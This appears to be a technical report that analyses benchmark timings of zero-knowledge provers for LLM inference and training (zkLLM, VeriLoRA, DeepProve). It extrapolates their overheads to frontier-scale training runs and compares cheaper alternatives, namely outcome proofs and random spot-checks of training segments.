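zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of LLaMA-2 7B on 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues multiply this by 32 layers to get about 25.5 minutes, 1.9 times the 803 seconds that zkLLM's developers reported. But the developers' figure is for a 13-billion-parameter model. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, their prover would take 432 seconds for the smaller model, and the gap is 3.5-fold.

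Another group came much closer to the published speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388.3 seconds for proving a complete LLaMA-2 7B inference with zkLLM. The developers' claim therefore looks plausible, and much of the gap probably comes from Xia and colleagues' setup. They ran a reworked version of the public code, which starts a new process for each stage and moves intermediate results to disk. This version also does not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so someone could alter the weights and the proof would still pass.

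For DeepProve, the group could repeat a published test under nearly the same conditions. With 24 processor threads and 512 tokens, DeepProve proved Gemma 3 at 57.1 tokens a minute, compared with the reported 64. The 57.1 figure excludes witness generation, in which DeepProve runs the integer version of the model before its proving timer starts, and the developers' figure probably does too. With witness generation included, the job took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens a minute.

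DeepProve also takes much longer per token on short texts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds for GPT-2 on 16 tokens with 32 processor threads, or 6.5 seconds per token. At the peak rates in the developers' paper, proving GPT-2 takes 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token. Proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. If the time grows linearly over that range, about two thirds of the 104 seconds is spent on work that does not depend on the length of the text.

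### What the slowdown ratios compare

Xia and colleagues also compare each proof with the same computation in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on the same machine. They report that proving is 249 times slower for zkLLM and 11,100 times slower for VeriLoRA, both with the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Dividing each proving time by the reported slowdown gives the implied time of the plain computation. The table compares these implied times with the minimum time an A100 would need for the arithmetic, excluding attention scores, at its rated 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

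| Test | Reported slowdown | Implied plain time | Minimum, whole model | Minimum, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 1,024 tokens | 341× | 99 ms | 48 ms | 1.5 ms |
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | 249× | 192 ms | 96 ms | 3.0 ms |
| VeriLoRA, 64 tokens | 5,000× | 7.6 ms | 6.0 ms | 0.2 ms |
| VeriLoRA, 512 tokens | 9,000× | 8.5 ms | 48 ms | 1.5 ms |
| VeriLoRA, 2,048 tokens | 11,100× | 23 ms | 191 ms | 6.0 ms |

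Xia and colleagues describe the zkLLM ratios as the slowdown for one proved layer, but the times without a proof match a forward pass through the whole model at half the chip's rated speed, and they double when the text is twice as long. A single layer would take 192 milliseconds only if it ran at less than 2% of the rated speed. The ratio therefore probably compares a proof of one layer with an unproved run of all 32. If so, the slowdown for this version of zkLLM is 32 times the reported ratio, or about 8,000 on 2,048 tokens.

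The VeriLoRA plain times, by contrast, are too short to cover the whole model. The time for a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens is 23 milliseconds, but the arithmetic alone for the whole model would take an A100 191 milliseconds at full speed. The 64-token time is also too short, because the chip needs about 14 milliseconds to read the model's weights from memory for the forward and backward passes. The plain runs therefore probably covered one layer.

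It is less clear whether the 253-second proof covers one layer or all 32. If it covers all 32, the reported ratio of 11,100 is about 32 times too high. Proving would then be about 350 times slower than plain computation, estimated as 32 times the measured time for one layer, and at most about 1,300 times slower than a chip running at full speed. If the proof covers one layer, the reported ratio is fair for that layer, but proving the whole step would take about 2.2 hours.

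The opening times suggest that the proof covers one layer. zkLLM spent about 12 seconds on openings for one layer at both text lengths, and VeriLoRA spent 11.5 seconds opening the frozen weights. Both tests used 7-billion-parameter models and the same type of commitment. If the proofs covered all the layers, the 327-second step for 13 billion parameters would also be faster than zkLLM's 803-second forward pass. However, Xia and colleagues call the result a fine-tuning step, and its time is close to the 122 to 249 seconds that VeriLoRA's developers report for whole models. The published figures do not show whether the proof covers one layer or all of them, so 253 seconds is best treated as a lower bound on the time for a full step.

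The study's lowest ratios, 92× and 143× for VeriDP, come from models with 17 and 513 parameters. At that size, the plain step takes about a millisecond, probably spent mostly on software start-up, which makes the proof look relatively fast.

### Where the time goes

No single operation dominates in every prover, as the shares of proving time measured by Xia and colleagues show.

| Prover | Test | Largest shares of proving time |
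|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer, 1,024 tokens | Openings 36%, witness generation 32% |
| zkLLM | One layer, 2,048 tokens | Witness generation 44%, openings 26% |
| VeriLoRA | 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Openings 47%, lookups 27–39% |
| VeriLoRA | 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | Lookups 27–39%, openings 26%, witness generation 16% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 on a GPU | Sumcheck and lookups together 45–63%, commitments 18–25% |
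| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | Commitments 56%, witness generation 14% |

The lookup range for VeriLoRA covers all text lengths. DeepProve's timers cannot fully separate lookups from sumcheck. As the text gets longer, witness generation takes a larger share in zkLLM and VeriLoRA, and openings take a smaller share.

Liang and colleagues more directly test the theory that matrix products are quick to prove. For four language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a 512-token text, the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax took 56 to 64% of that time, while the sumchecks for all the products with weight matrices took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds. The less favorable matrix products for the attention scores took another 4.6 to 10.3 seconds.

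In the cases Xia and colleagues measured, moving data between the graphics card, main memory and disk took at most 8% of the proving time. Running out of memory was a bigger problem. VeriLoRA's 13-billion-parameter test on 2,048 tokens needed 45.0 GB by the prover's internal count and 56.2 GB by an external one, so it did not fit on a 40 GB card. DeepProve failed on that card while committing to Gemma 3, which has only 270 million weights but a large vocabulary table that caused the failure. It worked on the 80 GB card, but the main memory it needed rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. DeepProve failed to run a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

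### Four software changes that canceled out

Better software could lower these costs without new hardware, but the gains are hard to predict. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, one after another, and timed the proof of one layer on 1,024 tokens:

1. Keeping the prover running between stages, so that it did not have to restart, saved 2.3 seconds.
2. Pippenger's algorithm, a standard way to speed up MSM by grouping points that share a multiplier, added 1.3 seconds.
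3. Keeping values as integers during witness generation added 2.2 seconds.
4. Keeping intermediate results on the graphics card instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3 seconds.

The total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Pippenger's algorithm has a fixed overhead, which outweighed its benefit because some of the openings were too small. Results for integer witness generation differed on the other server, where the same change saved 4.8 seconds, possibly because several users were competing for the disk. Some of the final timings also combine runs from both servers.

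The experiment does not rule out large further gains from software. The other group's result for zkLLM works out to 12 seconds per layer, a quarter of the time Xia and colleagues measured on 2,048 tokens. Splitting zkGPT's proof into groups of layers also made proving almost five times faster on the same machine.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a computation. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole computation becomes

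1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a new chip performs zkLLM's openings 100 times faster. On 2,048 tokens, openings take 25.5% of the time, so the whole proof becomes only 1.34 times faster. If the chip also speeds up witness generation 100-fold, the combined gain is 3.2 times. The two speedups do not multiply, because each applies only to its own part of the work. The remaining 30.5% of the original time limits the gain to 3.3 times, however fast the chip is.

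By the same law, accelerating the multiplications by weight matrices would help little. They take about a tenth of the proving time in the tests by Liang and colleagues, so proving them instantly would make the whole proof about 1.1 times faster. Eliminating the softmax work would make it 2.3 to 2.8 times faster.

*Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) accelerates sumcheck by keeping large tables on the GPU between rounds and moving the small final rounds back to the CPU. For a problem of size 2¹⁷, this made sumcheck and the work directly around it 7.99 times faster. Complete proofs for problems of size 2²⁴ to 2²⁷ became 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. If sumcheck also speeds up about eightfold at these larger sizes, Amdahl's law implies that it originally took 24 to 45% of the proving time. Even instant sumcheck would then make the whole proof at most 1.8 times faster. Xia and colleagues identify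 the commitment as the next bottleneck in this prover.

Speeding up one kernel can also leave another taking up almost all the remaining time. *ZKProphet* (2025) finds that NTT accounts for up to 90% of the time in optimized GPU provers for Groth16, a widely used proof system. At 90%, speeding up everything else could make the proof at most about 1.1 times faster. Most provers for large language models rely on sumcheck instead, so this bottleneck matters less for proofs of training.

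### Graphics processors

Using a graphics processor does not always make proving faster. In *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026) moved the MSM in PlonK, a general-purpose proof system, onto Nvidia V100 (16 GB) and A10 (24 GB) cards. Proving time rose steeply once the data filled the card's memory, and a well-configured CPU system could outperform their GPU version. This was an initial implementation, so the results reflect the difficulty of managing memory more than the limits of graphics processors.

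On the A100, Xia and colleagues found that simple sumchecks fully used the integer units but only 31 to 59% of the memory bandwidth, so faster memory alone would not speed them up much. Lookups used at most 5% of the bandwidth because threads waited for one another during batches of divisions. Memory can become the limit on a chip with more arithmetic units. In the custom chip design in *Need for zkSpeed* (2025), the sumcheck units wait for memory because each round writes updated tables back to it.

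Tensor cores offer much more arithmetic capacity on chips that AI developers already own. *TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds field arithmetic from low-precision matrix products and rewrites sumcheck and error-correcting codes as matrix multiplications. For a circuit with 2²⁵ multiplications, it produces a proof in 215 milliseconds, 955 times faster than on a CPU and 36.2 times faster than earlier GPU provers. These speedups are for complete proofs, so the limit that applied to Chimera does not reduce them.

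They may still not carry over to neural networks. A forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens involves about 10¹³ multiplications, or roughly 300,000 circuits of this size. At 215 milliseconds each, proving them would take about 18 hours, while zkLLM takes minutes because its sumcheck for matrix products does not treat every multiplication separately. A prover that combined both methods could be faster still, but Lu and colleagues do not report a test on a neural network. In such a prover, their method would mainly speed up the commitments, lookups and remaining sumchecks, by an amount that depends on how much of that work suits tensor cores.

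### Reconfigurable and custom chips

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, while custom chips have a fixed design for one task. Xia and colleagues review 20 accelerators for proofs, including designs for graphics processors. Only three had a test involving a neural network, in each case a convolutional one. One of the three is LegoZK, whose VGG16 results come from a simulation, not a manufactured chip.

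The reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. SZKP, a custom chip design, is more than 400 times faster than a CPU but only 12 times faster than a graphics processor. Developers of large models already have graphics processors, so the second comparison is more relevant to them. An FPGA design for hash-based commitments speeds up one kernel, proofs about the committed data, by up to 65 times, but a complete proof by only 3.85 times.

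Most of these accelerators also target the wrong operations for language models. Nine of the 20 focus on MSM or NTT, and none focuses on lookups for non-linear functions. Only one accelerates witness generation, and none reuses the commitments to frozen weights, although LoRA would allow this at every training step. The largest problem in the reviewed tests has 2³⁰ constraints, about a billion, so these designs are largely untested on the amount of data a large model produces.

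A custom chip may also become outdated before it reaches the market. In the past few years, many new proof systems have moved from 256-bit to smaller fields and from elliptic curves to hash-based commitments. Wang, Dong and Gao observe in *GenZA* that existing accelerators each support only one protocol, and they propose a more general design. Developers could also use AI chips they already own. One project cited by Xia and colleagues runs NTT on Google's TPU v6e up to ten times faster than an earlier GPU prover, but only matches that prover's speed on MSM.

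## How far measured costs are from a frontier training run

None of the benchmarks includes a proof of a complete pretraining step for a language model, so the cost of proving a frontier run can only be extrapolated from smaller or simpler proofs. The extrapolation below is this report's own arithmetic, based on published timings.

### The run and the baseline

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest estimate it had published as of September 2025. Later runs may have been larger, and the proving times below would be proportionally longer for them.

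Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second for matrix products. At 40% of that speed, a realistic level for large runs, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore need

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

For comparison, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the same speed per chip, that run would take 67 days.

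The table compares three proving times with the time the same chip would need for the plain arithmetic, excluding attention scores, at 40% of its rated speed. For an A100, 40% is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Proof | Operations | Plain time | Proving time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, forward pass, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens, A100 | 2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 = 5.3 × 10¹³ | 0.43 s | 803 s | 1,900 |
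| VeriLoRA, LoRA step, 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens, A100 | 4 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2,048 = 5.7 × 10¹³ | 0.46 s | 253 s | 550 |
| Attestable's claim, inference, 31 billion weights, one token, H100 | 2 × 31 × 10⁹ = 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000155 s | 1/53 = 0.019 s | 120 |

If the developer used the training cluster only for proving, 145 days of training would take about 750 years to prove at zkLLM's overhead, 220 years at VeriLoRA's and 48 years at Attestable's. To finish in 145 days, the developer would need 1,900, 550 or 120 additional clusters of the same size, respectively. Even 120 clusters would contain 12 million H100s.

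A proof of a frontier training run would also be unaffordable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. At the same price per hour of computing, a proof would cost $12 billion if it took 120 times as many hours as the training, and $190 billion if it took 1,900 times as many.

### Why these figures are not forecasts

zkLLM and Attestable prove only forward passes. Applying their overheads to training assumes that the backward pass and the update increase the proving work by the same factor as the plain arithmetic. VeriLoRA does prove a training step, but one in which almost all the weights stay fixed. The 253-second proof may also cover only one of the model's 32 layers. In that case the overhead would be about 17,600, and proving the frontier run would take 7,000 years. Attestable's rate is an unverified company figure for an 8-bit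 version of its model. Frontier training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from how well that text scores, and no benchmark covers this.

Sun and colleagues proved complete training updates, but for a small network. If the network is fully connected, a step with 10 million weights and 64 images takes about 6 × 10⁷ × 64 = 3.8 × 10⁹ operations, which an A100 at 40% of its rated speed would finish in 31 microseconds. A proof that takes just under a second would therefore take about 32,000 times as long as the step itself. This ratio does not apply to a frontier model, because proofs are relatively slow for small matrices.

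Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a still higher overhead, about 500,000, from Baker and colleagues. At that overhead, the proof would take 200,000 years on the same cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the overhead figure as a fair description of existing methods, although it is 260 to 4,200 times higher than the overheads in the table.

Newer chips could increase the overhead. An H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices about three times as fast as an A100, but executes ordinary integer instructions only about 1.6 times as fast. Where integer instructions limit the prover, as Xia and colleagues found for simple sumchecks, moving both training and proving from the A100 to the H100 would roughly double the overhead.

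### Larger matrices, longer texts and full gradients

Wider models should have a lower overhead. Liang and colleagues estimated proving times on an A100 for 14 language models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, each reading 512 tokens. The largest has 104 times as many weights as the smallest, but its estimated proving time is only 8.3 times as long, at 130.6 seconds instead of 15.7. The overhead relative to plain arithmetic at 40% of the chip's rated speed falls from about 15,000 times to 1,200 times. They added up separate measurements of individual operations, some of them interpolated, and did not time complete proofs.

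The overhead falls because the arithmetic per token in each layer grows with the square of the model's width, while the number of activations grows only in proportion to the width. Llama 3.1 405B is 3.2 times as wide as a typical 13-billion-parameter model and has about three times as many layers. It therefore needs 31 times as much arithmetic per token but has only about ten times as many activations and, for a text of the same length, about ten times as many attention scores. If proving time also grew tenfold, the overhead would fall from 1,200 to about 400. It could fall less, because some of the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of weights.

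Longer texts raise the overhead. Attestable claims a proving rate of 77 tokens a second on texts of 4,000 tokens and 53 on a text of 16,000. If the proving time per token has a fixed part and a part proportional to text length, the proportional part would account for 15% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 42% at 16,000. At 128,000 tokens, the prover would then handle about 14 tokens a second, a quarter of its rate at 16,000. The plain computation also slows at that length, so the overhead would rise by less than a factor of four. Developers usually save such long texts for a late phase of pretraining, which limits their effect on the total.

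Without a proof, training with full gradients takes about six operations per weight and token, compared with about four for LoRA. Proving it would also take longer, because the proof would have to cover the extra gradients and the update of every weight. If proving time stayed the same, VeriLoRA's overhead would fall from 550 times to about 370 times.

### Committing to a trillion weights at every step

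Liang and colleagues found that committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on one A100. At that rate, a trillion weights would take 34 to 39 hours on a single chip. In full training, the prover has to repeat this work after every update.

Whether committing to the new weights is a large part of the total depends on the batch size. With 4 million tokens per batch, a training step for a dense model with a trillion weights takes 6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10⁶ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 192,000 A100-seconds. The commitment adds 65 to 74% to the compute of that step. Adam's two running averages also change, and committing to them as well triples the added compute.

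| Tokens per batch | Plain step, A100-seconds | Commitment to weights | Commitment to weights and running averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 48,000 | 258–296% of the plain step | 775–888% |
| 4 million | 192,000 | 65–74% | 194–222% |
| 16 million | 768,000 | 16–18% | 48–55% |
| 64 million | 3,072,000 | 4.0–4.6% | 12–14% |

These percentages apply to dense models of any size, because the plain arithmetic and the commitment both grow in proportion to the number of weights. To keep the work of committing to the weights and running averages below 10% of the work in the plain step, the developer would need batches of 78 to 89 million tokens. Developers cannot raise the batch size freely, because beyond a certain point a larger batch barely improves each update.

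The prover may also need to commit to gradients, quotients, square roots and remainders. With ten committed values per weight instead of three, commitments would take about seven times as much work as a plain training step at 4 million tokens per batch, which is still small compared with an overhead of 120 times or more. For dense models, weight commitments would become the main obstacle only if the other proving work fell substantially.

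Better software could reduce commitment time. Liao and colleagues report commitment times that work out to between 23 and 52 seconds per billion weights, also on an A100, even though their commitments include intermediate values as well as weights.

Ordinary hashing is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports committing to all the intermediate values of an inference in 5.8 milliseconds. But the prover cannot directly open such a hash at the random points that sumcheck requires, so it would also have to prove the hash computation.

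The size of the commitments also matters. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a design for recording a training run step by step, warns that naive commitments to the weights, optimizer state and data would make the record prohibitively long. VeriLoRA's commitments for a model with 7 billion weights take up 183 MB, so 500,000 sets would take up 91 terabytes if nothing were reused.

### Mixture-of-experts models

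A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, which reduces the plain arithmetic but not the number of weights that training changes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion weights, but only about 32 billion are active for each token. With 4 million tokens per batch, a plain training step takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 6,100 A100-seconds.

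Every expert receives some tokens in such a large batch, so the update can change all trillion weights. Committing to the weights would take 20 to 23 times as long as the plain step, or 61 to 69 times as long if Adam's running averages are included. Commitments add little to the overhead of a dense model, but here they would be a major obstacle even if the rest of the proof took no time.

The prover also has to show that the router, the part that assigns tokens to experts, made the correct choices. This requires comparing scores, which is awkward in a finite field. Routing also makes the matrices smaller. If a router picks one of 32 experts for each token, a text of 2,048 tokens gives each expert an average of 64 tokens. Sumcheck saves less work on such narrow matrices. The prover could combine tokens from many texts to make the matrices larger, but this would take more memory.

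### Memory, parallel proving and communication

A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes. As 256-bit field elements, they take up 32 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 400 GPUs with 80 GB each. Storing Adam's two running averages for each weight triples this. The prover does not need to hold everything in memory at once, but it has to store the rest elsewhere or recompute it.

A prover that falls behind the training run also needs the old weights. One 16-bit copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. With 16 million tokens per batch, the run would have about a million steps, and saving a copy at every step would take 0.8 exabytes. The developer could save one copy in every 1,000 and repeat the steps in between, reducing storage to about 800 terabytes, not counting the running averages. But the repeated steps would take about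 as much computation as a second training run, and they would have to produce exactly the same numbers.

With the weights from every step available, many machines can prove different steps at the same time, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. Stacking steps, as in zkDL, does not reduce the commitment time either.

Combining the finished step proofs into one should add little time. At the rate Akgül and colleagues report for VFT, combining a million proofs would take less than 15 hours on four GPUs.

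Communication between machines is harder to estimate. Frontier developers split a model's layers, the matrices within them and each training batch across thousands of GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no existing proof system models this arrangement. Xia and colleagues measured data movement, but not across a large cluster.

### The break-even overhead

The table shows how low the overhead must be for a proof to add a given percentage to the compute bill. The last three columns give the improvement required from each starting point.

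| Added to the compute bill | Required overhead | Proving time on the training cluster | From 1,900 (zkLLM) | From 550 (VeriLoRA) | From 120 (Attestable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 14.5 days | 19,000× | 5,500× | 1,200× |
| 100% | 1 | 145 days | 1,900× | 550× | 120× |
| 1,000% | 10 | 4 years | 190× | 55× | 12× |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification makes economic sense at the frontier only if it adds a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. This is slightly stricter than the 10% target in the table.

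With 256-bit fields, even sumcheck, the part of the proof that needs the least compute, could exceed the 10% target. By the earlier rough estimate, sumcheck for a product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices would take about 0.7 times as long as computing the product at 40% of the chip's rated speed, and commitments and lookups would add to that. To meet the target, the developer would need smaller fields, wider matrices or chips better suited to field arithmetic, or would have to prove only part of the run.

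An easier target, a proof that costs ten times as much as the training run, would require a 12-fold improvement on Attestable's claimed rate, assuming the claim is correct and proving training has no higher overhead than proving inference.

### Whether past gains support extrapolation

Attestable's overhead is one-sixteenth that of zkLLM, which is about two years older. Two results from different developers do not establish a trend, and Attestable also used a different model, a newer chip and 8-bit matrix products. It has not released enough information to separate the effects of these differences from improvements in the proof system. If the overhead nevertheless continued to fall by a factor of four each year, it would go from 120 to 10 in less than two years, to 1 in about three and a half, and to 0.1 in about five.

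A closer comparison shows much less progress. Liang and colleagues built their prover with zkLLM's code for field and elliptic-curve arithmetic and tested it on the same type of GPU, a 40 GB A100. For a model with 13 billion weights, their prover takes 0.26 seconds per token and zkLLM takes 0.39, so theirs is 1.5 times as fast. The comparison is still inexact, because their test used text a quarter as long and timed only selected operations.

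Some improvements on a single model have been much larger. Sanjaya and colleagues made zkGPT 4.8 times faster on the same server, and the zkGPT paper reports a 185-fold gain over ZKML. But much of the 185-fold gain probably came from a one-time change, replacing a general-purpose system with one designed for language models.

Other reported gains, such as zkAgent's 767-fold speedup from avoiding repeated passes, do not carry over to training. Liang and colleagues point out that their system certifies a model with more than a billion weights in less time than Kaizen needs to prove one training iteration on a network with 10 million, but their system produces only an outcome proof.

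Using existing chips more efficiently could still reduce the overhead substantially. Lu and colleagues achieved a 36-fold gain on a general circuit by using tensor cores. If VeriLoRA gained as much, its overhead would fall from 550 to about 15. Nobody has tested this, and the gain may be much smaller for a prover that already handles matrix products efficiently.

Differences between test setups can affect timings as much as real improvements do. For instance, the two outside timings of zkLLM on LLaMA-2 7B differ fourfold. A trend in published timings could therefore reflect better test conditions as much as better proofs.

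Three more improvements as large as the one by Sanjaya and colleagues would reduce an overhead of 120 to about 1. An overhead of 550 would take four, and one of 1,900 would take almost five. Each improvement would have to speed up the whole proof and work alongside the earlier ones, which gets harder each time because of Amdahl's law.

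## Experiments that prove or check less than the whole run

A developer can avoid most of the work of a full training proof by proving only a property of the finished model, or by letting the verifier check a random sample of the training steps. Researchers have tested both approaches, in some cases on language models with billions of weights.

### Proving that a model is close to the best one

For some simple models, a verifier can judge the result of training without knowing how the developer trained the model. One example is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Its loss is bowl-shaped (convex) with a single lowest point, so every successful training run ends near the same weights, whatever the starting weights or the number of steps.

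In 2025, Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, built a proof of training on this property. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that the weights lie within a small distance ε of the best weights for that dataset. Nobody has to know the best weights. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl and grows with distance from it, at a rate that depends on how steeply the bowl curves. The penalty, which adds λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, guarantees a curvature of at least λ everywhere. It follows that

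distance to the best weights ≤ length of the gradient / λ.

For example, if λ = 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are at most 0.01 from the optimum. The developer therefore has to prove only one gradient computation over the whole dataset, even if training took thousands of iterations.

Rounding could make the gradient look shorter than it is. To prevent this, the prover tracks a lower and an upper bound for every value and uses the upper bound at the end. Rounding errors can then make the proved distance too large, but never too small.

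The method also closes a loophole in full proofs of training. A developer who chooses the random seed can train many times and produce a valid proof for whichever model it prefers. When Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models with 1,000 different seeds, up to 13.5% of the confident predictions (probability below 0.45 or above 0.55) on a dataset changed under at least one seed. Among 1,000 models drawn at random from within 0.01 of the optimum, no confident prediction changed.

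Proving took 0.22 to 4.89 hours on 16-core servers for five datasets, which had 30,162 to 1,048,575 examples and at most 121 features. The proved distance was below 0.01 in every case. The proof needed up to 246 times fewer logic gates than a proof of 1,000 passes through the data, but the developers estimate that it would need only about four times fewer multiplications in a system that works with field elements. One party also had to send the other up to 203 GB.

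Tan and colleagues tested only logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple type of classifier. They note that other researchers have rewritten the training of some small or specially regularized neural networks as convex problems, which might allow the technique to work on those networks. They say it cannot apply to the kind of network that Kaizen handles.

A model with a single weight *w* and the loss (*w*² − 1)² shows why. The loss is lowest at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, but the gradient is also zero between them, at *w* = 0, so a small gradient no longer shows that training succeeded. Adding the penalty with λ = 4 turns the loss into *w*⁴ + 1, which is convex, but its only minimum is at *w* = 0, so training no longer leads to either of the original solutions.

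Deep networks have further problems of this kind. Swapping two neurons along with their weights gives different weights but the same outputs, so there is no single best set of weights to be close to. Developers also usually stop training large language models long before the gradient reaches zero.

Even if the mathematics did extend to language models, the proof would save little computation. Proving time grows with the size of the dataset. Doubling the number of examples in a chess dataset raised it from 1.66 to 3.35 hours. Language models typically read most of their pretraining data only once, so computing one gradient over all the data takes about as much arithmetic as the training run itself.

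### Proving the loss of a finished model

The outcome proof by Liang and colleagues, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), works for language models because it does not depend on an optimum. Before the developer commits to the weights, the auditor fixes what to measure and which results to accept, but withholds the test sequences until afterwards. For a 512-token sequence, proving reportedly takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. The verifier checks a proof of 17 to 20 MiB in less than half a second.

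These proving times are sums of benchmarks for individual operations, which Liang and colleagues ran on synthetic tensors (arrays of made-up integers) with the real models' dimensions. Joining the operations into one proof could take extra time and memory. The benchmarks also do not include a proof of a real model's loss.

An auditor would need more than one test sequence to detect small differences in loss. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which extra training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 511 predicted tokens has a standard error of 2/√511, or about 0.09. One sequence could then reveal the 0.33 drop in those experiments, but could not reliably reveal a difference of 0.1. Ten sequences would reduce the standard error to about 0.03 and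 take 7 to 10 minutes to prove for the smaller models. The auditor would also need new sequences for each new model, because the developer has seen the old ones.

Changing what the proof measures adds little to the proving time, because the output layer accounts for at most 1.5% of it. An auditor could compare the losses on texts about two groups of people, or measure the loss on a single text that the developer may have used without permission. An unusually low loss would be evidence, but not proof, that the model had memorized the text.

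Like any outcome proof, a zkLLMPoT proof does not establish which data the developer used, how many steps the training took or how much compute it required. Xia and colleagues point out that the declared model size can also be misleading, because the proof is still valid if a provider chooses weights that make a large architecture behave like a much smaller model.

### Checking a random sample of the run

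Claims about the training process require evidence from the run itself. The developer can divide the run into segments and, at the end of each one, save a checkpoint containing the weights and the optimizer's running averages. It publishes a hash of every checkpoint and every batch of data. Each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. If the final weights did not come from the declared procedure, there must be at least one segment in which the declared steps do not lead from the starting checkpoint to the ending one.

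Once the developer has published all the hashes, the verifier picks segments at random. For each one, the developer either proves that it is correct or lets someone run it again. Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is correct with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independently chosen segments are all correct with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The verifier therefore finds at least one false segment with probability

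1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Segments checked (*k*) | Detection if *f* = 1% | Detection if *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.999% | 63.2% |
| 29,956 | Over 99.999% | 95.0% |

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the verifier has to check about 3/*f* segments for a 95% chance of detecting a false one, regardless of the length of the run. If 1% of the segments are false, 299 checks are enough for a run with 500,000 segments or one with 5 million.

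The developer must not be able to influence which segments are checked. If a hash of the published checkpoints determined the sample, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest developer could keep changing some harmless detail until it escaped detection. With a 5% chance of escape per attempt, this would take about 20 attempts on average. Either the verifier has to draw the sample after the developer commits to the checkpoints, or the chance of escape has to be negligible. Reducing that chance to 2⁻⁸⁰ would take about 5,500 checks at *f* = 1%.

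### Why a short deviation can escape

A dishonest developer can keep *f* very small. In a run of 500,000 one-step segments, *f* = 0.01% is 50 false steps, but a single one may be enough. Suppose the developer secretly trains another model, swaps its weights into the declared run at step 300,000, and then follows the declared procedure to the end. All the later segments are correct, because each one starts from the checkpoint before it. With 299 checks, the verifier has a 0.06% chance of finding the false step, and it would have to check 95% of the segments to have a 95% chance.

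The verifier could also limit how far each weight may move in one step, if something enforces the limit at every step. If each weight may change by at most 0.0001 and the replacement requires a change of 0.01, the developer needs at least 100 false steps. With 100 false steps, the chance that 299 checks find at least one is still about 6%.

### Repeating the whole run

An auditor who repeats every step can detect even a single false one. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approach in 2024. The trainer and the auditor each run the declared procedure and arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where each hash summarizes two at the level below. If the two top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes 19 comparisons for 500,000 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the disputed segment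 to decide who is right, which also protects the trainer from a false accusation.

The scheme works only if two honest parties get exactly the same weights, but different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. Srivastava and colleagues ran each intermediate computation in 64-bit floating point and rounded the result to 32 bits, which removes most of these differences. But if two chips compute values on either side of a rounding boundary, the rounded results still differ. Rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

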